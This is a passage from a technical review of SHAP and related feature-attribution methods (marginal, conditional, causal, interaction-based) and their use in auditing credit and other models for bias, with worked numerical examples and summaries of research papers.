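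They also prove that conditional SHAP has the same problem when the two inputs have equal effects on the outcome and symmetrical causal roles. Their experiments add little to this proof because they used the SHAP software's marginal mode, which they caution does not exactly implement the conditional version. It is also unclear how much two inputs' effects must differ before their ranking becomes stable. At a correlation of 0.9, one experiment shows no reversals once the effects differ by 0.2, while another still shows reversals 40 per cent of the time at a difference of 0.5.

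### A score near zero for race and a large gap between races

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026), a paper for an October 2026 conference on automated software engineering, reports a case where the two kinds of measurement give very different results. The FairLint-DL tool is a code editor add-on that checks a dataset for bias before a developer builds a model from it. It trains a small neural network, with about 4,000 parameters, and analyses that. On the Adult income data, the same census records that Frye and colleagues used, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010 but a demographic parity ratio of 0.564.

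The first number is in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a high income divided by the probability of a lower one, so an attribution of 0.010 changes the odds by about 1 per cent. Years of education scored 0.891 and age 0.690. The tool used Kernel SHAP, which fills in missing inputs from their marginal distribution, so the figure concerns the network's direct use of race.

The second number is the rate at which the network predicts a high income for one group divided by the rate for another, with the lower rate on top. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. A ratio of 0.564 means that if the network predicted a high income for 25 per cent of the group with the higher rate, it would do so for about 14 per cent of the other. The ratio reflects every source of the difference in predictions, including education, occupation and marital status.

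The two numbers are therefore compatible, just as a score of 0 for group was compatible with a gap of 16 points in the postcode example. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race influences the predictions through correlated inputs, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose one person in seven belonged to the smaller group, race shifted the log-odds equally for everybody, and the importance is the average absolute attribution, as is usual. An importance of 0.010 would then imply a difference between the groups of about 0.04 in the log-odds, or 4 per cent in the odds. That difference is very unlikely to produce a ratio of 0.564 by itself.

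However, race need not affect everybody equally. The average would also be 0.010 if race moved the log-odds by a full point for one person in a hundred and had no effect on anyone else, which would be a serious context-dependent bias. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari could have tested which explanation is right with a counterfactual test on race alone, but they did not.

The tool has a measure based on altering protected attributes, and it exceeded the tool's threshold for 96 per cent of the people analysed. But the measure combines race with age, sex and native country. According to the paper's formula, it is also high whenever the network's prediction for a person is uncertain, even if altering these attributes makes no difference.

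The ratio also needs caution because it comes from a sample of 500 people and is given without a margin of error. The tool forms its two groups by splitting each attribute's numerical code at zero, which Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge does not suit attributes with more than two categories. Race has five in these data, so it is unclear which groups the ratio compares. The tool also analyses its own network, so a lender or employer who trained a different model on the same records might get different figures.

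Conditional SHAP would probably have given race a higher score, but perhaps not by much. The full difference between the groups' predictions counts only in the orders where race comes first, which are a small share when there are a dozen or more inputs. In most other orders, inputs such as education and occupation have already supplied much of the information that race carries. An auditor could therefore find a modest conditional score for race even when the difference between the groups is large, and would still have to compare their predictions to measure that difference.

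## The view that scores need causal knowledge

Marginal and conditional SHAP both need only a trained model and a sample of data. Some researchers argue that this is too little to explain why an input matters, because the same correlation can arise in several ways. In the postcode example, nine people in ten have the postcode typical of their ethnic group. Landlords may have kept one group out of certain districts, so group membership influenced where people live. Or a family's place of origin may have determined both its group and the district where it settled. The data would look the same in either case. On this view, whoever explains the model must also supply knowledge of what causes what, usually as a causal graph.

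### Causal graphs, colliders and suppressors

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. A graph for lending might have an arrow from job to income and another from income to savings, so that job affects savings through income. It might also have arrows from age to both savings and years in work. Savings and years in work would then be correlated because age affects both, although neither affects the other.

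A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Suppose an applicant's bank balance depends on their financial health and on the number of days since payday, which are unrelated. Among applicants with exactly £500, the two become related, because someone who still has £500 the day before payday is probably in better financial health than someone who has £500 the day after. Comparing only people with the same value of a collider creates a correlation between its causes, which statisticians call collider bias.

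Days since payday is also a suppressor. It doesn't predict financial health by itself, but it improves a prediction made from the balance because it accounts for some of the variation in balances that is unrelated to financial health. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that published definitions of a suppressor partly contradict one another. Martin and Haufe use the term for any input connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. In this example, the collider is the balance, which lies on the path between days since payday and financial health.

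### Replacing conditioning with intervention

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula and change the value function to

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

To calculate v for a set of known inputs S, we set those inputs to the applicant's values and delete every arrow that points into them, since their usual causes no longer determine them. The remaining inputs take their values according to the arrows that are left. An input with a cause in S shifts to the values it tends to have when that cause is fixed, while an input that is only a cause of something in S keeps its usual distribution. We then average the model's output over the resulting cases. We repeat this for every S to get all the terms of the Shapley formula.

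Janzing and colleagues used the same expression to defend marginal SHAP, but they applied it only to the entries typed into the lender's software. Heskes and colleagues applied it to the attributes of the people themselves, where changing one attribute may change others.

In the postcode example, the model is 50 + 10z and does not use group, and the applicant has postcode z = +1 and group g = +1. If group influences postcode, setting group to +1 gives nine people in ten the postcode +1, so the expected score is 58. The causal scores are then 6 for postcode and 4 for group, as in conditional SHAP. If family origin instead causes both, setting group does not change postcode, and the expected score stays at 50. The causal scores are then 10 for postcode and 0 for group, as in marginal SHAP.

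Heskes and colleagues worked out the scores for four causal structures that all produce the same data. The table applies their formulas to the postcode example. The last column shows scores for an asymmetric variant, proposed by Frye, Feige and Rowat in 2019, that averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects.

| Source of the correlation | Marginal: postcode, group | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
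|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group influences postcode | 10, 0 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 2, 8 |
| Postcode influences group | 10, 0 | 6, 4 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| A common cause influences both | 10, 0 | 6, 4 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Each influences the other | 10, 0 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |

The marginal and conditional scores are the same in every row because neither method uses the graph. Heskes and colleagues consider this a fault, since people who ask for an explanation usually want to know about causes. In their example, a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and 6,200 for a day in December. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October and mild for December. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, the asymmetric variant attributed them mostly to the season, and causal Shapley values attributed them to both.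 Heskes and colleagues find the last explanation the most natural, but this is their own judgement, and they acknowledge that user studies are still needed.

A causal score can miss differences between groups that matter in an audit for discrimination. The average scores of the two groups differ by 16 points in every row of the table, yet the causal score for group is 0 in two of them. A lender who could argue that group and postcode only share a common cause would get a causal score of 0 for group without changing any decisions. That score would be defensible as a measure of what group membership causes, but applicants in the lower-scoring group would be no better off.

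### Direct and indirect shares

Heskes and colleagues also divide each score into a direct share, which comes from the model's own use of the input, and an indirect share, which comes from the input's influence on other inputs. Suppose that the inputs in S are already set, we now add input i, and R stands for the inputs still unknown. For this one order,

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)]$$

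$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)]$$

The direct part is the change in the expected output when we enter the applicant's value of i in the model without changing the unknown inputs. The indirect part is the further change when the unknown inputs respond to i.

Suppose a lender's model is 50 + 5g + 5z, where g is the applicant's group and z is their postcode, in a population where group influences postcode. If the group is entered first, g = +1 directly raises the expected score by 5, from 50 to 55. It also makes a postcode of +1 more likely, which indirectly raises the expected score by another 4, to 59. If the postcode is entered first, the group adds 5 points directly and nothing indirectly, because the postcode is already known. Averaging the two orders gives the group a score of 7, of which 5 is direct and 2 is indirect.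 The postcode gets the remaining 3 points. Conditional SHAP would give each input 5.

The direct share is the same as the marginal score, and a counterfactual test on group would again find a difference twice as large. The indirect share is easier to misread because half of the orders leave out the effect of group through postcode. The full effect is 4 points, so anyone who takes the share of 2 as the size of the proxy effect will underestimate it by half. The asymmetric variant does better here because it always puts the group first. It gives the group 5 direct points and 4 indirect ones, and the total of 9 is half the 18-point gap between the groups' averages.

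*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) makes a similar division without a graph, splitting a conditional SHAP score into a part from the model's use of the input and a part from the correlated inputs. In the paper's example, a court predicts reoffending from past reoffending alone, in a population where race is correlated with past reoffending. A defendant can see from the first part that the model does not use race, and from the second that race is still associated with the prediction.

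This split repairs a weakness of conditional SHAP. In the original postcode example, it divides the group's ambiguous score of 4 into 0 points from the model and 4 from correlation. Because the split uses no causal arrows, the correlation part would be 4 in every row of the table above, regardless of where the correlation comes from. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens agree that causal relations are more intuitive, but they settle for correlation because causal knowledge is often unavailable. This may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a group does worse through its postcodes, whatever the history behind them.

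### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe make a stronger case for causal knowledge with a problem in which an ordinary Shapley score invites a plainly wrong conclusion. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading G depends on the carbohydrate eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y, which is 1 or 0:

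$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate. The graph has an arrow to glucose from both breakfast and diabetes, which makes glucose a collider and breakfast a suppressor.

The probability of diabetes given both inputs follows from Bayes' rule and is about

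$$P(Y=1\mid G,C)=\sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G-0.4\,C-109)\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 97 per cent if the patient ate 30 units of carbohydrate and 0.2 per cent if they ate 90. A large breakfast accounts for the high reading, so the doctor no longer needs diabetes to explain it.

The ordinary Shapley score for breakfast is the average of two terms:

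$$\phi(C)=\tfrac12\bigl[\mathbb{E}(Y\mid C)-\mathbb{E}(Y)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\mathbb{E}(Y\mid C,G)-\mathbb{E}(Y\mid G)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is zero because breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. The second compares patients with the same glucose reading. Because glucose is a collider, this creates a negative correlation between breakfast and diabetes, so the score for breakfast is lower the more a patient ate. Someone who reads scores as causal effects would conclude that one large breakfast protects against diabetes.

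Martin and Haufe's alternative, causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley), still observes the input under study but sets the other inputs by intervention. The second bracket becomes E(Y | C, do(G)) − E(Y | do(G)). If someone writes 130 on the laboratory form regardless of the patient's blood glucose, the number carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast and diabetes remain unrelated. The bracket is therefore zero, and so is the whole score for breakfast. The score for glucose does not change, because nothing in the graph causes breakfast and it makes no difference whether we observe breakfast or set it.

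The following scores, in percentage points, are for two patients with a glucose reading of 130. The starting point is the average risk of 15 per cent.

| | Ate 30 | Ate 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 97 | 0.2 |
| Shapley: breakfast | +40 | −9 |
| Shapley: glucose | +42 | −6 |
| cc-Shapley: breakfast | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley: glucose | +42 | −6 |

Unlike the ordinary scores, the cc-Shapley scores don't add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average. For the patient who ate 30, they account for 42 of the 82 points. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating the input under study differently from its context.

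The same effect can reverse the sign of a real cause's score. In a second simulation, the inputs are body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar. A high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise the two blood measurements. The ordinary Shapley scores for a high BMI are nevertheless negative, because at a given blood reading a high BMI is an alternative explanation to diabetes. The cc-Shapley scores are positive and identical to what an analyst would get by looking at BMI alone. Martin and Haufe do not recommend looking at every input alone, since some inputs matter only in combination. They also tried the method on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph biologists had already worked out, and the differences were milder. One protein had a slightly positive association with the target both by itself and in cc-Shapley, but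 a mixed or negative one in its ordinary Shapley scores.

These examples show that a reader without causal knowledge can get the sign of an effect wrong, but not that the ordinary score was wrong about the prediction. Given the reading, learning that the patient ate a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and an accurate model has to use that information. Martin and Haufe explain the outcome itself, using the best possible prediction from each set of inputs, and deliberately ignore the peculiarities of any one trained model.

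This is a serious limitation for an auditor. Suppose an employer's aptitude test underrates one ethnic group, although the groups are equally able. An accurate model of ability would add points for members of that group to correct the test. Group membership would then have the same role as breakfast, and its cc-Shapley score would be zero, even though the model uses the group directly and a counterfactual test would show a large difference for every applicant. The auditor would want to know about this correction, whether or not it is fair or lawful.

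Causal Shapley values do not solve the breakfast problem either. They give breakfast a score when we apply them to the model's output, because the model uses it. If we apply them to diabetes itself, no input gets a score, because neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes.

### The Bank of England staff simulation

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 blog post by Cickovic and Serafino, gives evidence that correlated inputs cause trouble on a larger scale. Both are on the Bank of England's model review staff, and the blog publishes staff members' own views. Cickovic and Serafino generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, and in both the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20,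 which they consider typical of credit and economic data.

Cickovic and Serafino trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one input, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when someone shuffles an input's values. They then compared each method's ranking of the top ten inputs with the ranking by the true weights, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the exercise 500 times.

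Agreement was close to 1 for every method when the inputs were independent. When they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the true top three inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and make it harder to see what drives a model.

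The first half of this conclusion depends on what the methods are for, and the second half goes beyond the evidence. The test compared explanations with the process that generated the data, but SHAP and LIME have access only to a model trained on that data, which may have learned something different. If the outcome depends only on postcode but the trained model relies partly on ethnic group, an explanation that ranks ethnic group highly describes the model correctly and would still score worse in this test.

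Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) separate these two sources of error in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten inputs and a linear rule for approval, trained neural networks on them, and compared the explanations with the true effects. SHAP scores for a linear model depend on the applicant's distance from the average, so an applicant with below-average income gets a negative score for income even if higher income helps approval. When Ragodos and colleagues divided the scores by this distance, the average rank agreement with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6, so much of the apparent error came from treating a score as an effect.

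Some of the remaining error came from the models. With the adjusted scores, agreement improved as the network became more accurate, and when the credit score and the presence of a co-signer no longer depended on other inputs. Ragodos and colleagues point out that correlated inputs allow a model to reach the same predictions in other ways. But even their most accurate network, which ranked a random approved applicant above a random refused one 99 per cent of the time, did not yield perfect explanations. A network this accurate can still weigh its inputs differently from the true rule, so this result does not show how much of the error that was left came from the explainer.

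In the Bank staff's simulation, linear regression is the best test of the explainers. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the true weights almost exactly, unless the noise was very large or some inputs nearly duplicated others. Marginal SHAP should then rank the inputs by weight multiplied by spread, which matches the ranking by weight if all the inputs vary equally. A poor result for a random forest is much harder to interpret, because when two inputs are correlated, many of the forest's trees can use either one. The forest may therefore depend on an input that has no weight in the rule that generated the data.

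The simulation is also weaker support for causal scores than it may appear. Its true weights are direct effects, so if some inputs had influenced others, causal Shapley values would have moved credit from the inputs with large weights to the inputs that influenced them, and could have done worse by the same standard. The simulation does show that the top of a SHAP ranking is not a reliable list of what matters in the world when the inputs are correlated. Treating it as one is a common mistake. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model.

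### Equally accurate models with different explanations

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) tested whether accurate models reach the same prediction in different ways. The study trained five types of model on 24 datasets. Four were built from decision trees and the fifth was logistic regression, which is linear. The study then compared the SHAP rankings of each pair of models on the test cases where all five made the same prediction, about two-thirds of the total. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear model.

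Thackshanaramana examined 200 people in the Census Income data for whom a tree model and logistic regression predicted the same income class. The tree model's leading inputs were marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of logistic regression were years of education, sex and age. An auditor checking for discrimination would find sex near the top of only one explanation, yet both explanations could be correct. The relationship column records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a tree model can learn much of what it needs about sex without using the sex column. Its bias would then run through a proxy, whereas the bias in logistic regression would come directly from sex.

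The models differed slightly in accuracy. The tree models averaged between 81.8 and 82.7 per cent, and logistic regression averaged 79.2 per cent. Two models also counted as making "the same prediction" if they gave the same yes-or-no answer, even if one put the probability at 51 per cent and the other at 99 per cent. SHAP explains numerical outputs, so it is not surprising that such different numbers have different explanations.

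The explainers may also have contributed, because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression. In a check on five datasets that used LIME for every model, the difference between the two kinds of pair was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller difference to LIME's linear approximation, which makes all models look more alike. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that using two versions of SHAP produced some of the original disagreement.

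In one experiment on identical data, tree and linear models had an average correlation of 0.37, while pairs of tree models that differed only in their random seed agreed perfectly. The perfect agreement is weak evidence that the type of model explains the difference, because the study used default settings, under which this tree method makes no random choices and a new seed reproduces the same model. Neural networks, whose training does involve chance, disagreed substantially with one another in 34 per cent of comparisons.

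According to the study's theorem, tree and linear models will continue to disagree, however much data they have, if the true relationship contains an interaction. A linear model cannot represent the interaction, so it spreads the effect across individual inputs. The theorem applies to many real problems, including any in which working hours count differently for women and men, but not to the Bank staff's data, where the outcome was a plain weighted sum. If those models relied on the wrong inputs, the likelier reasons are correlation and the way each type of model handles it. Thackshanaramana's results make it credible that fitted models caused some of the misranking in the simulation, but they cannot show how much. Cickovic and Serafino could have found out by comparing each explanation with its own model, for instance by changing one input at a time and recording the output.

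### Unknown and disputed graphs

The main objection to causal versions of SHAP is that they require a well-specified causal graph, which most practical projects lack. Cickovic and Serafino raise this objection and add that these methods take a lot of computation. They suggest sorting correlated inputs into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting a score for each group. Martin and Haufe concede that obtaining a valid graph usually takes expert knowledge. They also assume that no hidden variable causes two of the variables in the graph, and they say that assumptions of this kind are typically an oversimplification.

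Heskes and colleagues require less causal knowledge. Their method uses a partial order, in which the user sorts the inputs into stages but need not know how the inputs within a stage affect one another. For the bike rentals, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then all the weather measurements. The user must still decide whether the correlations within each stage come from a common cause or from mutual influence. That decision can change a score from 0 to 4, as the postcode table showed.

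Another approach is to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and removes the links between those that become independent once others are known. It then weights each input's score by the strength of its causal paths to the outcome. But correlations alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow. The four structures in the postcode table produce identical data, so an algorithm could not identify the right row from any amount of data on those two variables. Martin and Haufe recovered graphs from data in a simulation of 3,000 random systems. Their algorithm could find the directions because the relationships were linear and the noise did not follow a bell curve. An auditor would have to show that real lending data meet these conditions.

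The damage from a wrong causal graph depends on the type of error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster causal method that follows a model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the case, letting each input change in response to its causes. In a simulation with known causal effects, the method ranked the inputs with no causes of their own almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well, and conditional SHAP did considerably worse. The test favoured both causal methods, because they were given the true mechanisms as well as the true graph. When the graph was deliberately corrupted, removing or reversing arrows made the new method's results worse, but adding false arrows did almost no harm. A plausible reason is that the method estimates each arrow's strength from data, so a false arrow gets a strength near zero. A hidden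 common cause distorted the size of the scores, because the method counted that cause's influence as a direct effect of the input.

This suggests that an auditor who is unsure whether an arrow belongs should include it. That would not help with a dispute over an arrow's direction. Disputes about protected attributes are often about direction, or about whether the attribute causes anything at all. It is not even clear what setting a person's ethnic group would mean. It could mean changing their name, their upbringing, or only how a bank clerk treats them, and each of these implies different arrows. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues also state that their method is unsuitable for finding a model's idiosyncrasies, since it is meant to recover causes in the data.

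Supporters of causal scores reply that leaving out the causal graph is also an assumption. Heskes and colleagues show that their method gives the same scores as marginal SHAP if all the correlations between inputs come from hidden common causes, and the same scores as conditional SHAP if all the inputs influence one another. Someone who uses either version of SHAP to explain why a group does badly is therefore making one of these assumptions, probably without noticing, and both are unlikely to hold for inputs such as age, job and income.

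The reply is persuasive when the scores are meant to describe people's circumstances, but much less so against Janzing and colleagues, who use marginal SHAP only to describe the software. An auditor needs a causal graph to find out how group membership led to lower scores, but not to find out whether the model uses the group directly. When a graph is needed, the auditor could calculate the scores under each plausible one. In the postcode example, the group's score would range from 0 to 8, and the auditor could report that range with the assumptions behind each figure.

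People who agree on the causal graph can still get different scores. For the model 50 + 5g + 5z, the same graph gave the group 7 points in the ordinary causal version and 9 in the asymmetric one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise both versions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. The ordinary version sometimes sets an effect to the applicant's value while leaving its cause unknown, which they regard as incoherent. The asymmetric version never gives a cause a share of the credit for working together with its effect. Their own method assigns credit to the arrows in the graph, and they show that it is the only method that meets four requirements. As with Lundberg and Lee's theorem, this is persuasive only to someone who accepts the requirements.

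The criticism of the asymmetric version matters because that version can miss context-dependent bias. Heskes and colleagues consider a model whose output is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. A lender's model would behave this way if it approved only women with regular hours and men with irregular hours. Suppose that sex and working hours are independent and evenly split. For an approved applicant, causal Shapley values give each input one quarter. If the auditor adds an arrow from sex to working hours with a strength of zero, the asymmetric version must put sex first. Knowing only an applicant's sex leaves the chance of approval at one half, so sex gets a score of 0 and working hours get one half, even though changing the applicant's sex would still reverse every decision. Sex and ethnic group come before jobs, incomes and postcodes in almost any graph an auditor would draw,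 so the asymmetric version, which best measured the proxy gap, would miss this bias completely.

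## The view that scores must include interactions and subgroups

Marginal, conditional and causal SHAP fill in missing inputs differently, but all three give each input a single score. Some researchers see the single score as the larger problem, because a bias such as penalizing irregular hours only for women depends on two inputs together. They either also score combinations of inputs or split the population into subgroups for which the model behaves differently.

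### Two biases with the same scores

The credit model 50 + 5g + 5c adds the effects of group g and work pattern c, where c = +1 means regular hours. By contrast, the model 50 + 10gc multiplies the two inputs. As before, the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1.

For an applicant with g = c = +1, both models return 60. In the second model, knowing only the group leaves the expected score at 50, because the effects of the two work patterns cancel out. The same is true of knowing only the work pattern. Whichever input comes second therefore adds all 10 points, and averaging the two orders gives each input 5, the same as in the additive model.

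| Applicant | 50 + 5g + 5c | SHAP score for g | 50 + 10gc | SHAP score for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = +1, regular hours | 60 | +5 | 60 | +5 |
| g = +1, irregular hours | 50 | +5 | 40 | −5 |
| g = −1, regular hours | 50 | −5 | 40 | −5 |
| g = −1, irregular hours | 40 | −5 | 60 | +5 |

Moving the first applicant to the other group lowers the additive model's score by 10 points and the second model's score by 20. If the applicant worked irregular hours, the same move would still lower the additive model's score by 10 but would raise the second model's score by 20. The second model therefore favours one group among people with regular hours and the other group among people with irregular hours. Its scores average 50 in both groups, so a comparison of averages finds no gap, even though changing any applicant's group would change their score by 20 points.

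SHAP scores do show that group matters in the second model. Within each group, half the applicants have a score of +5 for g and half have −5, so the signed average is 0, but the average absolute score is 5, as in the additive model. A ranking by absolute scores therefore looks the same for both models and does not show the reversal. The reversal would be visible in a plot of the individual scores with a different colour for each work pattern.

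Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, recommend plotting each person's score for a feature against the feature's value. They did this for blood pressure, using a model of mortality trained on 14,407 Americans. People with the same reading had different scores, and colouring the points by age showed that the model assigned more risk to high blood pressure in younger people.

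However, the auditor has to pick the right input for the colours. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that such patterns become hard to see when several inputs interact.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME's result for 50 + 10gc depends on how it weights the altered copies. In this example, switching an input off changes it to its other value. For the applicant with g = c = +1, the original and the copy with both inputs changed score 60, while the copies with only the group or only the work pattern changed score 40. LIME fits a linear formula to these four outputs, with no penalty for complexity, coding each input as 1 if unchanged and 0 if changed.

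If the four cases have equal weights, the average output is 50 with the group unchanged and 50 with it changed. The coefficients for group and work pattern are both 0. An auditor would conclude that neither input matters to the model, although these are the only two it uses.

If the weights instead fall with distance, as they normally do in LIME, to 0.5 for each copy with one change and 0.25 for the copy with two, the coefficient for group is

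$$\frac{1(60)+0.5(40)}{1.5}-\frac{0.5(40)+0.25(60)}{0.75}=53.33-46.67=6.67$$

If the weights fall faster, to 0.1 for one change and 0.01 for two, the coefficient is 16.4. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the coefficient approaches 20, which is how much the score falls when only the group changes. In the additive model, the coefficient is 10 whatever the weights are.

A narrow neighbourhood is therefore better for finding this bias, but the coefficient still describes one applicant. For a member of the same group with irregular hours, it would be −6.67 under the first set of unequal weights. Ribeiro and colleagues advise reporting how well the line fits, which would help. The fitted line explains none of the variation with equal weights and a fifth with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, but all of it in the additive model. A poor fit shows that the coefficients leave something out, but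 not which inputs are involved.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

A simple calculation distinguishes the two models. The interaction between g and c is

$$v(\text{both})-v(g)-v(c)+v(\text{none})$$

This is the effect of learning both inputs minus the effects of learning each one alone. For the additive model it is 60 − 55 − 55 + 50 = 0, and for the other it is 60 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 10.

When a model has more inputs, the result depends on which of the others are already known. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues computed for models built from decision trees, average over all the possibilities:

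$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

The 2 in the denominator divides the interaction equally between the two inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defines an input's main effect as its SHAP score minus its shares of all interactions. In the additive model, g has a main effect of 5 and no interaction, while in 50 + 10gc it has a main effect of 0 and receives half of an interaction of 10.

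Halving the interaction explains why equal SHAP scores went with counterfactual differences of 10 and 20. Changing the group reverses the whole interaction, but the group's SHAP score includes only half of it. This can give an individual SHAP score the wrong sign. In the model 50 + 6g + 10gc, an applicant with g = +1 and irregular hours scores 46. The group adds 6 points if it comes first and subtracts 4 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is +1, even though the same applicant would score 54 in the other group. Separating the SHAP scores by work pattern would not reveal this reversal, because the score for g is positive for every member of group +1. The interaction values reveal it, because the interaction of −10 outweighs the main effect of +6.

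In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, being male always raised the predicted risk, so the ordinary scores for sex had the right direction. The interaction values also showed that the difference between men and women was largest at about age 60, which the researchers think may reflect men's higher rate of death from heart disease at that age. This is good evidence that interaction values can show how the size of an effect varies. Because the effect of sex never changed direction, the example does not test whether analysts would notice a reversal.

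Interaction values also depend on how SHAP fills in missing inputs. The postcode model 50 + 10z ignores the applicant's group, so marginal SHAP gives an interaction of 0. Conditional SHAP gives 60 − 60 − 58 + 50 = −8, because someone who knows the postcode learns nothing more about the score from the group. That figure reflects information that postcode and group share in the population. An auditor who wants to know whether the model itself combines two inputs should use the marginal version, although it again tests the model on unrealistic applicants.

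### Effects that need three inputs

Suppose a lender deducts 12 points from women under 25 who work irregular hours, and nothing from anyone else. If we compare such an applicant with a man over 25 who works regular hours, ordinary Shapley values give −4 each to sex, age and working hours. Methods that score combinations of inputs divide the same 12 points in different ways.

| Method | Each input alone | Each pair | All three together |
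|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | −4 | none | none |
| SHAP interaction values | +2 | −6 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | 0 | −4 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to triples | 0 | 0 | −12 |

Every row adds up to −12. In the SHAP interaction values, being a woman has a main effect of +2, even though no woman gains anything from this rule. The method overstates the pairwise interactions, and the main effects offset the excess.

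Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, criticise the older index for such errors and propose the one in the last two rows. The user first chooses the size of the largest combination to score. If this is two, an input's own score is the change it produces when nothing else is known. To score a pair, the method calculates the four-term difference for every ordering of the inputs, given the inputs that come before both members of the pair, and averages the results.

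The new index avoids the misleading +2, but it folds effects that involve three or more inputs into the scores for pairs, just as ordinary SHAP folds the effects of pairs into the scores for single inputs. An auditor who sees −4 for women with irregular hours cannot tell whether all of them lose 4 points or only those under 25 lose 12. Scoring triples resolves this example, but the same problem would return if the model used a rule that combines four inputs.

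Dhamdhere and colleagues also examine majority rules. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least two of the conditions female, under 25 and irregular hours. For an applicant who meets all three, SHAP interaction values give one third of the refusal to each input and 0 to each pair, as if the model simply added the inputs up. For someone 25 or older, being female and working irregular hours lead to refusal only together, which counts as +1. For someone under 25, either is enough for refusal, which counts as −1, and the two cancel. The Shapley-Taylor index gives one third to each pair and nothing to the single inputs, which at least shows that the inputs interact. This matters because sex decides the outcome for anyone who meets exactly one of the other two conditions.

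*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, a method that finds interactions in one step and scores them in another. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the four-term difference twice, once with all other inputs at the applicant's values and once with them at a reference case's values. It squares the two results before averaging them, so the +1 and −1 in the majority rule do not cancel. It then merges overlapping pairs into sets. Each set's score is the change in output when its members take the applicant's values and all other inputs stay at the reference values.

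Tsang and colleagues object that the sign of an interaction in the Shapley-Taylor index can mislead. Suppose a lender deducts 10 points for being a woman, 10 for irregular hours and a total of 12 for both. The interaction is −12 + 10 + 10 = +8, because the two deductions overlap. Someone could easily take the +8 to mean that the lender favors women with irregular hours, when it treats them worst. Archipelago would score the pair at −12, which is easier to understand but doesn't show that the deductions overlap.

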